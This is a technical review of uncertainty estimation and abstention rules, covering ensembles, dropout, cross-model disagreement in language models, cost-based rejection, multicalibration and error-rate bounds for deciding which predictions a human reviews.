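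Mucsányi and colleagues found that the two parts are hardly separate in practice. Across twelve methods on ImageNet, the rank correlation between them ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. Some correlation is natural, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet and so harder to learn, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this could account for a correlation of at most 0.45.

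The overlap is greater still when a reviewer compares predictions of equal confidence. With two categories, confidence determines the entropy of the average, so at a fixed confidence the two parts have a fixed sum. If one is higher, the other is lower by the same amount, so both give the same information. A method presented as measuring two kinds of uncertainty therefore gives the reviewer only one second estimate. With more categories, this is only approximately true.

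The high correlations don't show whether that one estimate helps find errors, because both parts tend to rise as confidence falls, which alone can produce a strong correlation over a whole test set.

In a separate experiment that comes closer to the question, Mucsányi and colleagues measured how well each method's uncertainty score ranked errors. For methods that produce a range of probabilities, they used whichever of fourteen ways of turning the range into one score worked best. Most methods had an error-detection AUROC within 0.014 of an ordinary network's. Newer methods did no better than deep ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout. Two methods, which train a network to output a distribution over probabilities directly, ranked errors considerably better, but their networks were less accurate, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers measured accuracy after abstention.

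### What ensemble disagreement measures

A common argument for ensembles is that their members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. If so, disagreement could mark inputs on which the network is too confident. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this argument while controlling for the uncertainty of the individual networks. With two categories, their starting point is the identity

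2μ(1 − μ) = 2σ² + average of 2p(1 − p)

where p is a member's probability, μ is the average probability and σ² is the variance across members. The left side is the ensemble's uncertainty, and the right side is disagreement plus the average uncertainty of the members.

They trained ensembles of five networks, using ten designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and compared ordinary test images with images from shifted datasets. As expected, the variance among the members' predictions was higher on the shifted images. But when they compared images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, the variance was almost the same for both. The remaining differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. So the members disagreed more on shifted images mainly because each was less certain about them.

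Abe and colleagues show that exact Bayesian inference, unlike a deep ensemble, gives higher variance on shifted data even after one controls for noise in the observations. They show this in a simpler model, where exact inference can be computed. They conclude that the members of a deep ensemble are not a faithful sample from the Bayesian posterior.

This weakens the usual reason for expecting ensemble variance to help, but variance may still help. Abe and colleagues compared kinds of data rather than right and wrong answers. They also held the members' average uncertainty fixed, rather than the ensemble's confidence. By the identity above, if two images have the same average member uncertainty, the ensemble is already less confident about the one with more disagreement.

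Their other result may matter more to a reviewer. As with dropout runs, averaging the networks' predictions improves on the members' average Brier score by exactly the variance of their predictions. Abe and colleagues compared this improvement, image by image, with the improvement from using one larger network, and found a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 0.76 on a newer test set. Ensemble disagreement could therefore help a reviewer who has only a single small network's confidence, because it shows where that network's probabilities would probably improve. A reviewer who already uses the ensemble's average has less to gain.

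### Recent tests of Monte Carlo dropout

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested whether dropout variance rises where training data are missing. They generated points from a known curve, left out the middle of the range, and fitted a small network with dropout. For comparison, they fitted two Bayesian models to the same data.

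The Bayesian models gave wide intervals in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout network gave intervals of roughly constant width everywhere, whether it was trained on 15, 50 or 150 points. In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the training data, the dropout network made large errors in the hole, but its variance did not increase there. Changing the random starting weights altered the fitted curve but not this pattern.

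When Djupskås and colleagues combined networks trained from different starting weights, the intervals widened in the gap. These networks disagreed most where they had no data, unlike different dropout masks of the same network. This agrees with the theoretical case for ensembles, but Abe and colleagues' results suggest that in image classification, each member's own confidence already reflects much of the extra uncertainty.

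These are small regression problems, where the network predicts a number and there is no predicted confidence to hold fixed. Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting the method altogether would take more experiments. The usual explanation for why dropout variance should find errors is that it is high on unfamiliar inputs, and their result shows that we can't assume this.

Results from medical images are harder to interpret. *Confidence is Not Reliability* (Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues, 2026) used 20 dropout runs to find mistakes in two networks' outlines of brain tumours. The networks label every voxel, a small cube of the scan, as inside or outside each region of the tumour. The test set had 126 patients.

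Entropy had an error-detection AUROC of 0.977 for one network and 0.975 for the other. Mutual information, which depends on disagreement between dropout runs, had 0.981 and 0.969. For both networks, the difference between the two measures is much smaller than the variation between patients. Because each label is a yes or no, entropy ranks the voxels exactly as confidence does, so these figures give little sign that dropout improves on confidence. The AUROCs are high partly because most voxels are easy to classify, with 98.5% having a predicted probability below 0.05.

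The second network was much worse in the enhancing tumour, the part that takes up contrast dye and matters most for judging treatment. Its average entropy there was 0.054, close to zero, although its Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions, was only 0.714 out of 1. Entropy was about as low for patients with poor outlines as for patients with good ones. The overall AUROC, near 0.98, did not show that the network was confidently wrong in this region.

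Wong and colleagues also report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.915 for the same region, which is hard to believe. They calculated it over voxels that were truly tumour or had a predicted probability above 0.1. With a cutoff of 0.5, a correctly labelled voxel's predicted probability is at most 0.5 from its true label, so an ECE of 0.915 means that at least 83% of those voxels were wrong. The Dice score pooled over all patients could then be at most 0.29. A few patients with very large errors might explain the difference from the reported average Dice score of 0.714, but a mistake in the calculation seems more likely, so the ECE is best left out of the evidence for overconfidence.

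*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) also found that plain entropy did better than mutual information under Monte Carlo dropout. The paper attributes this to dropout approximating the Bayesian posterior poorly and to entropy also including aleatoric uncertainty.

### Uncertainty unrelated to confidence

If variance fails because it mostly repeats confidence, a signal unrelated to confidence might do better. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models* (Güneş, 2026) in effect tested such a signal. Güneş trained a compact network to label organs in small CT images and to estimate its own epistemic uncertainty. On 17,778 test images, the correlation between that estimate and confidence was only 0.017.

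The new estimate was nearly unrelated to errors, with a correlation of 0.010, compared with −0.534 for confidence. Güneş suggests that the new estimate failed because it repeats what confidence already measures, but the correlation between the two was only 0.017, which doesn't support that explanation. The new estimate seems to be mostly noise.

These three correlations are enough to estimate what a reviewer would gain from the signal at equal confidence. The standard formula for a partial correlation, which removes the linear effect of confidence, gives

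(0.010 + 0.017 × 0.534) / √((1 − 0.017²)(1 − 0.534²)) ≈ 0.023

In a sample this large, a correlation of 0.023 is probably not just chance, but the signal explains only about 0.05% of the variation in errors that confidence leaves unexplained. A signal can therefore be independent of confidence and still be useless for predicting errors.

### Grouping loss in language models

The same question arises for language models, because there are several ways to measure confidence in a written answer. *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) uses two. The first is to have the model state a probability for its answer. The second is to ask the model the same question several times and use another program to check whether the answers contradict one another, with more agreement giving higher confidence.

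They asked about 30,000 questions with known answers: when a person was born, who founded a company and who composed a piece of music. They then estimated a lower bound on the grouping loss with the decision-tree method of Perez-Lebel and colleagues, using the model's internal representation of each question. Their published Brier scores exceed 1, so the scores must add up the squared errors for both outcomes. The table halves the scores to match the one-class scale used above.

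| Model and source of confidence | Birth dates | Founders | Composers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, stated probability | 0.0081 | 0.0044 | 0.0105 |
| Mistral 7B, stated probability | 0.0019 | 0.0041 | 0.0478 |
| LLaMA 7B, agreement between answers | 0.0014 | 0.0028 | 0.0234 |
| Mistral 7B, agreement between answers | 0.0011 | 0.0002 | 0.0048 |

The largest value, for composers with Mistral's stated probabilities, means that the chance of being right typically differed by about 22 percentage points from the average for answers with the same stated confidence. Most of the other values are much smaller. Calibration loss was at least four times as large in every case, so these models had a more basic problem: their confidence didn't match their average accuracy.

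A small average grouping loss can still hide a serious problem for some groups. Mistral's confidence, measured by agreement between its answers, was close to its accuracy on birth dates overall. But Chen and colleagues found that the match was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for Indian and Chinese people. It was also better for people with many links to their Wikipedia pages than for obscure ones. The grouping loss was only about 0.001, the value that would result if, for example, 2% of the questions belonged to a group whose accuracy was 25 percentage points lower at the same confidence.

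Popularity therefore works as a second estimate on its own, and a reviewer can look it up without knowing whether the answer is correct. It probably predicts errors for much the same reason as proximity, because a model's training data usually contains less about obscure people.

### Why repeated sampling misses a consistent error

Asking a language model the same question several times shows how stable its answer is. But the answers all come from the same probability distribution, so asking more times only measures that distribution more precisely. If a model gives one answer to a question 98% of the time, ten samples will all agree about 82% of the time, whether that answer is right or wrong. Agreement therefore cannot distinguish a fact the model has learned from a mistake it has learned equally well.

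Like extra dropout runs, extra samples bring in no new evidence about the true answer. A different model might.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned this into three scores based on the similarity in meaning between written answers:

self-inconsistency = 1 − average similarity among one model's own answers

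total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between that model's answers and those of a set of models

cross-model disagreement = total uncertainty − self-inconsistency

A model that always gives the same answer has a self-inconsistency of 0. If that answer's average similarity to the other models' answers is 0.3, the total uncertainty and the cross-model disagreement are both 0.7. If the average similarity is 0.95, both are 0.05.

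The main experiment used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers, on ten tasks including question answering, mathematics, translation and summarisation. A larger language model judged whether each answer was correct. Hamidieh and colleagues pooled the tasks and sorted the answers into thirds by self-inconsistency. In the most consistent third, wrong answers had more cross-model disagreement than right ones. This difference was still significant among the most consistent 5% of answers, where repeated sampling does not reveal errors. It was smaller in the other two thirds.

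Part of that difference could come from pooling the tasks. In summarisation, models often fail and can write many different valid summaries, while in translation they are usually right and their answers are similar. Disagreement could therefore be higher on the harder task without being higher for the wrong answers within it. Hamidieh and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting each task separately. With ten sampled answers for each measure, total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than self-inconsistency on all ten tasks. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, 0.14 on a conversational question set and 0.13 on German-to-English translation. It was much smaller on grade-school mathematics and on questions about common misconceptions.

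On seven of the ten tasks, abstaining on the answers with the most cross-model disagreement gave a worse risk-coverage curve than abstaining on the least consistent answers. Total uncertainty, which includes both disagreement and inconsistency, gave the best curve on all ten. Much of the improvement from adding disagreement seems to come at low coverage, where the system answers only the questions with the lowest uncertainty scores. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy at 90% coverage was 64.0% with or without disagreement, but adding it reduced the area under the full curve from 0.254 to 0.208 (lower is better).

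Hamidieh and colleagues also tested two larger commercial models on short factual questions. Total uncertainty raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced both, and the size of the gain may well differ for them.

### A second model's surprise

Collecting answers from five models is expensive. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose a cheaper method in which a second model reads the first model's answer without writing one. At each position in the answer, the second model gives a probability p to the word or word fragment that the first model chose. Over an answer of T such pieces, or tokens, the second model's surprise is its perplexity:

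perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ)

In an example from Gorbett and Jana, one model gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, when the correct year is 1941. If a second model assigns "1942" a probability of 0.02, the perplexity of that one-token answer is 50, compared with 1.25 at a probability of 0.8. Gorbett and Jana also tested a variant that averages the second model's entropy across token positions. Entropy measures the model's overall uncertainty about the next token.

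They used seven small models and up to 15 pairs of models per task. The table shows the mean error-detection AUROC for each score.

| Task | First model's entropy | Second model's perplexity | Second model's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | 0.595 | 0.727 | not stated for all pairs |
| Trivia with a supporting text | 0.732 | lower on several pairs | 0.743 |
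| Trivia without a supporting text | 0.779 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.584 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

On the multiple-choice questions, the second model's perplexity beat the first model's entropy for 12 of 15 pairs. On trivia without a text, the first model's entropy was slightly better. Gorbett and Jana therefore overstate their results when they claim in the abstract that both new scores beat the first model's own uncertainty across the benchmarks.

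A simpler check, whether the second model's own answer matched the first model's, gave a higher AUROC than perplexity on every task. The difference was largest in mathematics, where the AUROC was 0.898 for matching answers and 0.623 for perplexity. Writing an answer takes more compute than reading one, so perplexity may still be worth using on a large volume of questions. In many pairs, the second model was also much more accurate than the first. In one of the mathematics pairs, the first model was right 37% of the time and the second 90%. With a pair like that, an organisation that has enough compute for the second model to answer every question could simply use those answers.

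On the multiple-choice questions, the AUROC had almost no relation to the difference in accuracy between the two models, and some of the best results came from pairing models of similar size from different developers. A more accurate second model did help on trivia, which seems reasonable because a model that hasn't learned a fact has little basis for assigning a low probability to a wrong version of it.

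### When models share the same mistake

Disagreement can find an error only if the second model does not repeat it. Take 1,000 answers of equal confidence, of which 50 are wrong, and suppose the second model agrees with 90% of the right answers. The result depends on how many of the wrong answers it repeats:

| Share of errors repeated | Errors where the models disagree | Error rate where they disagree | Error rate where they agree |
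|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30 of 125 answers | 24% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 5 of 100 answers | 5% | 5% |
| 96% | 2 of 97 answers | 2.1% | 5.3% |

When two models disagree, the first model's answer is more likely to be wrong only if the second model repeats the first's errors less often than its right answers. If it repeats both equally often, disagreement adds no information, however common it is. If it repeats errors more often, the answers on which the models disagree are more likely to be right than those on which they agree.

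Hamidieh and colleagues found that cross-model disagreement had a higher AUROC on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right than on tasks where they had different strengths, with a correlation of 0.72 across tasks. When the models tend to get the same questions right, they agree on correct answers and give a variety of wrong ones. When the models have different strengths, one model's correct answer often differs from the others' answers. The correlation rests on only about ten tasks, but this explanation is plausible.

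Gorbett and Jana found a similar pattern within tasks. For one pair of models on the multiple-choice questions, the second model's average perplexity was about nine times higher when only the first model was wrong than across the other outcomes, including questions both got wrong. The second model's perplexity is therefore a much weaker sign of a shared mistake than of a mistake by the first model alone.

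They also report one pair for which the method did worse than chance. Qwen 7B's perplexity on Mistral 7B's answers to trivia questions with a supporting text had an AUROC of 0.42, compared with 0.847 for Mistral's own entropy. Gorbett and Jana attribute the failure to shared gaps in knowledge, since the two models' accuracies differed by only one percentage point. Shared gaps may be part of the cause, but models with similar accuracy can make different errors. Mistral's perplexity on its own answers did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.30, so the wording of correct answers may have raised their perplexity under both models. Gorbett and Jana mention elsewhere that unexpected phrasing can raise the perplexity of a correct answer.

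The models in both papers probably learned from overlapping text, which Hamidieh and colleagues warn can make disagreement underestimate uncertainty. If a false claim is common on the web, several models may repeat it with high confidence. No measure of their disagreement would then reveal the error, so a reviewer would need an outside source to find it.

### Equal confidence and better rankings

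These studies control for different things, and some do not control for confidence at all.

| Second estimate | What the researchers held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity, Xiong and colleagues | Predicted confidence, by matching images | Isolated images riskier in most networks |
| Atypicality, Yuksekgonul and colleagues | Predicted confidence, within ranges | Atypical inputs riskier |
| Features of the question, Chen and colleagues | Stated confidence or agreement between answers | Risk differed between groups |
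| Cross-model disagreement, Hamidieh and colleagues | Self-inconsistency, within thirds and the lowest 5% | Wrong answers had more disagreement |
| Ensemble variance, Abe and colleagues | Average uncertainty of the members | Similar variance on ordinary and shifted images; no test of errors |
| Dropout and other methods, Mucsányi and colleagues | Nothing | Ranking about as good as an ordinary network's |
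| Dropout mutual information, Wong and colleagues | Nothing | Ranking about as good as entropy's |
| Second model's perplexity, Gorbett and Jana | Nothing | Better ranking on some tasks |

A proof by Pepe and colleagues implies that a better overall ranking can still be evidence that a signal adds information beyond confidence. Hamidieh and colleagues' total uncertainty, which combines self-inconsistency with cross-model disagreement, ranked errors better than self-inconsistency alone on every task. Disagreement therefore very likely adds information beyond self-inconsistency, even without a comparison of predictions with exactly equal self-inconsistency.

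The same reasoning applies to Gorbett and Jana's multiple-choice results, but it depends on how good the first model's confidence was. For one model, OLMo 7B, entropy had an AUROC of 0.503, no better than chance, while perplexity reached 0.599. A second model can easily beat such a weak score, but it might add much less to a well-chosen confidence measure, such as the first model's probability for the option it chose among the four.

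A second estimate that ranks errors no better than confidence does may still predict errors among equally confident predictions. The studies of dropout and ensembles therefore don't show that variance is useless, but they leave much less reason to expect it to work. There is direct evidence that risk differs with distance at equal confidence, and with cross-model disagreement at equal self-inconsistency. But two answers can be equally consistent over ten samples even if the model gives one a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.90, so the model's own probabilities might already provide part of the information that disagreement adds.

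## Abstention rules that use two signals

A second uncertainty estimate can predict errors among equally confident predictions without changing which predictions go to a reviewer. Whether the selection changes depends on how much harm an error does, how much work a review takes, and how much the estimate changes the probability of error.

### Chow's cost rule

Suppose a wrong automatic decision costs E, a review costs R, and the reviewer is always right, although real reviewers also make mistakes. If a prediction has a probability r of being wrong, deciding automatically costs rE on average, while a review costs R whatever the answer turns out to be. Deciding automatically is therefore cheaper when

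r < R/E

If an error costs €100 and a review €5, the system should decide alone only when the risk of error is below 5%. This rule goes back to Chow's 1970 paper. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold a prediction falls. If a review costs 20% as much as an error, accurate confidences of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, because both put the risk of error below 20%.

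*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the cost of review varies with the input, as it would if some files took longer to read. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) allows different mistakes to have different costs, and its rule compares the expected loss with the cost of rejecting. Suppose a review costs €2, passing a deepfake as genuine costs €100, and labelling a genuine photograph synthetic costs €20. The system should label an image genuine without review only if the risk of error is below 2%, but it can label one synthetic if the risk is below 10%.

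With two signals, the quantity to compare with R/E is r(c, u), the probability of error given both the confidence c and the second estimate u. Take the earlier flag, which split 1,000 predictions at 0.95 confidence into 200 with a 21% risk and 800 with a 1% risk. Its effect depends on the threshold:

- Above 21%, the system decides all 1,000 automatically, with or without the flag.
- Between 5% and 21%, the flag sends 200 predictions to review that confidence alone would have let through.
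- Between 1% and 5%, confidence alone would send all 1,000 to review, and the flag clears 800 of them.
- Below 1%, a reviewer reads everything.

If a review costs €10 and an error costs €100, a prediction is worth reviewing when its chance of being wrong is above 10%. Relying on confidence alone leaves 50 errors, which cost €5,000. Using the flag as well requires 200 reviews, which cost €2,000, and leaves 8 errors, which cost €800, for a total of €2,800.

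A weak signal changes decisions only in a narrow range of thresholds. Gardoș's median gap of about 0.03 would correspond to error rates of roughly 8.5% and 11.5%, so using variance would change decisions only if R/E were between those rates. Even at a threshold of 10%, where it helps most, it would lower the total cost by only 7.5%.

### A pair of cut-offs

In practice nobody knows r(c, u), so engineers have to approximate it. The simplest way is to accept a prediction only if its confidence is above one cut-off and its second uncertainty estimate is below another.

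The ideal boundary between accepting a prediction and abstaining is a curve along which the required confidence rises with the variance. Suppose the regression described earlier shows that a calibrated network's odds of error double whenever the variance quadruples. To accept only predictions with at most a 5% risk of error, the system should then require a confidence of 0.95 at the median variance, 0.974 at four times the median and 0.905 at a quarter of it.

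Using a separate cut-off for each signal replaces that curve with a right-angled boundary, so the rule can accept a riskier prediction than one it withholds. For example, a rule that requires a confidence of at least 0.95 and a variance of at most four times the median accepts a prediction with 0.95 confidence and 3.9 times the median variance, which has a 9.4% risk. It withholds a prediction with 0.99 confidence and five times the median variance, which has a risk of only 2.2%. However, two cut-offs are easy to explain and audit, and an analyst with few labelled errors may not be able to estimate the curve anyway.

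The two cut-offs also have to catch different predictions. Alshamlan's rule for brain scans withheld predictions with confidence below 0.6 or entropy above 1.0. With four categories and natural logarithms, entropy can exceed 1.0 only when confidence is below about 0.67. The entropy cut-off could therefore add only predictions with confidence between 0.60 and about 0.67, so it could not catch any confident errors. The rule did well among unconfident predictions. It withheld 18 predictions. If all 18 had been errors, the selective risk would have fallen from 3.40% to 1.63%, and the rule achieved about two-thirds of that reduction.

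### A combined score

Another approach merges the two signals into one score and sets a single cut-off on it. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, propose a formula called SIRC, for softmax information retaining combination. With confidence c as the main score, and the sign reversed so that higher values mean more uncertainty, it is

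uncertainty = (1 − c) · (1 + exp(−b(s − a)))

Here s is a second score that tends to be low for unfamiliar images. Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the average of s on familiar images, and b to one divided by that standard deviation. The formula multiplies the network's uncertainty, 1 − c, by a factor that grows as s falls. The factor is 1.05 when s is average, 2 when it is three standard deviations below average, and 8.4 when it is five below. An image with a confidence of 0.95 and an s five standard deviations below average gets the same combined uncertainty as an image with a confidence of 0.60 and an average s.

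Xia and Bouganis designed SIRC to reject both misclassified images and images that belong to none of the network's categories. They assume that s doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on images that do belong to those categories, and their results support this. For networks trained on 200 ImageNet categories, their two versions of s had error-detection AUROCs of 0.476 and 0.481, slightly worse than chance.

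SIRC reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted, on average across nine sets. With a cut-off that accepted 95% of the correct predictions, softmax entropy alone accepted 38% of the unfamiliar images, and combining it with one of the second scores reduced this to 30%. The AUROC for ordinary errors fell by less than 0.002. Existing methods that add or multiply their component scores did much worse on ordinary errors, with AUROCs of 0.806 and 0.602 compared with 0.904 for plain confidence, although their components also differed.

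This helps protect against strange inputs, but it doesn't help find the 50 wrong answers among 1,000 familiar images classified with 0.95 confidence. An engineer could use variance in SIRC by entering its negative as s. But a variance one standard deviation above average would raise the uncertainty by only 8%, regardless of how variance was related to errors in the labelled data. The result also isn't a probability of error, so the engineer would still have to calibrate it before comparing it with R/E.

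The combination can also be learned from labelled errors. In *DEGRE*, Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues (2026) train a small network on held-out medical images to predict whether an ensemble is wrong. They report that it reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by 68.2% on average compared with a standard ensemble. The network's inputs are the ensemble's confidence and what they call its disagreement. The abstract equates disagreement with variance, but the paper's formula is the entropy of the average prediction. With two categories, that entropy depends only on confidence, so the learned rule has no second signal.

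Some of the gains also rest on very little data. For detecting bleeding on head CT scans, the area fell from 0.0334 to 0.0089 with five networks. The reported rejection rates are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests a test set of only 30 images. In a set that small, moving one error from the middle of the ranking to the end changes the area by about 0.024, almost the whole drop.

### Recalibration within groups

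An analyst can measure the error rate separately for predictions with low, medium and high variance, and use it to correct the confidence in each group, instead of inventing a formula. In the earlier example, a similar correction changed a confidence of 0.95 to 0.99 for some predictions and to 0.79 for others.

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025), which studies when to replace a model's labels with an expert's, gives an extreme example of what goes wrong without this step. Suppose a model's uncertainty is low on a group of inputs it always gets wrong and high on a group it always gets right. A rule based on uncertainty then sends the correctly labeled inputs to the expert first, which wastes nearly all the expert's time.

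Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the general form of this correction in 2018 under the name multicalibration. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, apply it to language models. Let f be the confidence and Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The confidence is perfectly multicalibrated if

E[Y − f | f = p, group g] = 0

for every confidence level p and every group g. Ordinary calibration is the special case with one group that contains everything. The basic procedure has four steps:

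1. Round each confidence to the nearest point on a grid.
2. For every combination of a confidence level and a group, subtract the average confidence from the share of right answers.
3. Find the combination in which the squared difference, multiplied by the combination's share of the data, is largest. Shift the confidences in it by the difference.
4. Repeat until no combination has a large difference left.

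The repetition is necessary because groups can overlap, so a correction for mathematics questions may worsen calibration on difficult questions. Variance groups don't overlap, and *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) notes that one can calibrate non-overlapping groups separately.

Small groups are the main danger. If a combination holds 50 predictions with a true risk of 5%, the measured error rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the correction may make the confidence less accurate. Detommaso and colleagues saw this happen when they tested four language models with at most 13 billion parameters on six question-answering datasets, using clusters of similar questions as groups. On all six, the basic procedure had a higher (worse) average Brier score than a calibration method that ignored the groups.

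The paper's revised procedure corrects all confidences above or below a given level together, fits a straight line on the logit scale instead of applying a constant shift, and stops when the Brier score on separate validation data no longer falls. It did better than a single line fitted without groups on four datasets and equalled it on the other two. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, the Brier score fell from 0.3045 to 0.2281 with the single line and to 0.2254 with groups, so nearly all the improvement came from ordinary calibration. The groups may still have mattered for particular topics, but an organisation should probably fix the average confidence before adding a second signal.

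### Why one number is enough after recalibration

Once an analyst has estimated r(c, u) well, the abstention rule no longer needs c or u separately. The estimate already takes both into account:

P(error | r, c, u) = r

Chow's rule then compares this risk with R/E. Two predictions with a risk of 4% should get the same treatment, even if one has 0.97 confidence and high variance and the other has 0.93 confidence and low variance. A system that uses variance to recalibrate and also rejects every prediction above a variance cut-off counts the same evidence twice.

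Recalibration within groups can change the ranking of predictions because it applies a different transformation to each group. For example, the confidence of a high-variance prediction might fall from 0.96 to 0.90 while that of a low-variance one rises from 0.94 to 0.97. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) states that a strictly increasing transformation of the confidence leaves selective accuracy unchanged. The earlier point that calibration cannot improve a ranking applies to a single transformation of this kind.

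Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan (2025) prove in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* that a model trained to predict a classifier's errors can do better than the classifier's own estimate only where multicalibration fails for some group, and that every such failure can be used to build a better error predictor. So if a second estimate still helps after recalibration, some group is still miscalibrated. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) extends this to abstention, where how well a classifier can predict its own mistakes limits how far its ranking falls short of a perfect one.

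The second signal can also enter the probability during training. *CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that use hospital notes to predict outcomes such as death within seven days. Training pulls each patient's predicted risk towards the outcome rate among the most similar patients in the training data. Predictions are then ranked by entropy alone. For death within seven days, the area under the risk-coverage curve fell from 0.008 to 0.002, while Monte Carlo dropout gave 0.009. The training method gives extra weight to rare outcomes, which tends to push predicted risks above the true rates, so part of the gain may come from correcting this.

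### An example with 10,000 predictions

Even a good second signal may not be worth a reviewer's time. Suppose a system makes 10,000 predictions, of which 4,000 are confident, and 80 of the confident ones (2%) are wrong. The 800 confident predictions with the highest variance contain 40 of those errors, whereas a random 800 would contain 16 on average. Variance is clearly informative, since using it to choose which confident predictions to review finds two and a half times as many errors.

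But the 800 least confident of the other 6,000 predictions are wrong 25% of the time. A reviewer who reads those finds 200 errors.

| Which 800 predictions the reviewer reads | Error rate | Errors found | Worth reading if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident of the other 6,000 | 25% | 200 | 4 reviews |
| Confident, highest variance | 5% | 40 | 20 reviews |
| Confident, chosen at random | 2% | 16 | 50 reviews |
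| Confident, from the 3,200 with lower variance | 1.25% | 10 | 80 reviews |

If there is time to review only 800 cases, the reviewer should ignore variance and read the least confident predictions. With more time, the reviewer should continue in order of increasing confidence until the next batch has an error rate below 5%, and then read the confident predictions with high variance.

By the cost rule, the variance signal changes decisions about confident predictions only if an error costs between 20 and 80 times as much as a review. Below that range, none of the confident predictions are worth reading, and above it, all of them are. If an error costs 30 times as much as a review, reading the 800 flagged predictions takes 800 reviews and saves as much as 1,200 reviews would cost. At 60 times, confidence alone would justify reading all 4,000, but with the variance signal reviewers can skip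 the 3,200 that aren't flagged.

The best review order can also change if confident errors do more damage. A newsroom, for example, might publish confident labels at once but check doubtful ones again before using them. If a confident error does more than five times as much damage as an unconfident one, the 800 high-variance predictions are the better choice even for the first 800 reviews.

The signal in this example is much stronger than the one Gardoș reports. If 10% of the predictions in Gardoș's top band are wrong, the published gap of 0.040 between the top and bottom fifths implies that the top fifth's error rate is about 1.2 times the average. With a signal of that strength, the 800 confident predictions with the highest variance would contain about 19 errors instead of 40.

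### Bounds on the error rate of accepted predictions

An organisation may want a guarantee about the error rate among the predictions it accepts, as well as a low expected cost. The standard tool is the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound. An analyst applies a fixed rule to labelled cases and counts k errors among the n predictions the rule accepts. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which the chance of k or fewer errors would be 5%.

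With no errors, the calculation is short. If the true error rate is r, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. So 100 accepted predictions without an error show that the rate is below about 3%, and it takes 299 to get below 1%. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n. In the example above, the 3,200 confident predictions with lower variance contain 40 errors, so their error rate is 1.25% and the bound is about 1.6%.

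Alshamlan's rule accepted 982 predictions, of which 22 were errors. The upper bound on its error rate would be about 3.2%, only slightly below the 3.40% error rate of the classifier without abstention. This bound would be valid only if Alshamlan had chosen the cut-offs without looking at those images.

Conformal risk control gives a different kind of guarantee. It requires the labelled cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one population satisfy this, while a changed population generally does not. The method needs no assumption about the network or the shape of the data. To limit automatic errors to a share α of all cases, an analyst picks the loosest cut-off for which

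(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is now the number of all labelled cases, and k is the number that the rule both accepts and gets wrong. With 999 labelled cases and a limit of 1%, the rule may make up to nine such errors.

*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) stresses that this limit is on errors as a share of all cases, including those the system withholds. If the system decides 20% of cases automatically and makes errors in 1% of all cases, 5% of its automatic decisions are wrong, and this is the rate that matters to a user who receives one.

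Conformal risk control cannot be applied directly to the error rate among accepted predictions, because the standard proof requires a loss that never increases as the cut-off becomes stricter, and this error rate can increase. If a rule accepts 100 predictions with 5 errors, and a stricter cut-off removes 10 right answers, the error rate rises from 5% to 5.6%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) therefore provides a guarantee that holds only as the amount of data grows, and suggests upper confidence bounds, such as the binomial one, as an alternative that gives high-probability control. The binomial bound holds for at least 95% of the samples that an analyst might have drawn, whereas conformal risk control keeps the error share below α on average over those samples.

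### Separate data for choosing and certifying

A binomial bound assumes that the rule was fixed before anyone counted its errors. Suppose an analyst tries 20 pairs of cut-offs, each of which accepts 100 predictions with a true error rate of 3%. Each pair has a 4.8% chance of showing no errors, so if the results were independent, the chance that at least one pair would show none is 62%. The analyst would choose that pair and report a 95% upper bound of 2.95%, which is below its true error rate. The reported bound would therefore be too low 62% of the time, when it should be too low at most 5% of the time.

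In practice, different pairs of cut-offs accept many of the same predictions, so the problem is usually smaller than this. But it gets worse as an analyst tries more combinations, and two signals give many more combinations to try than one.

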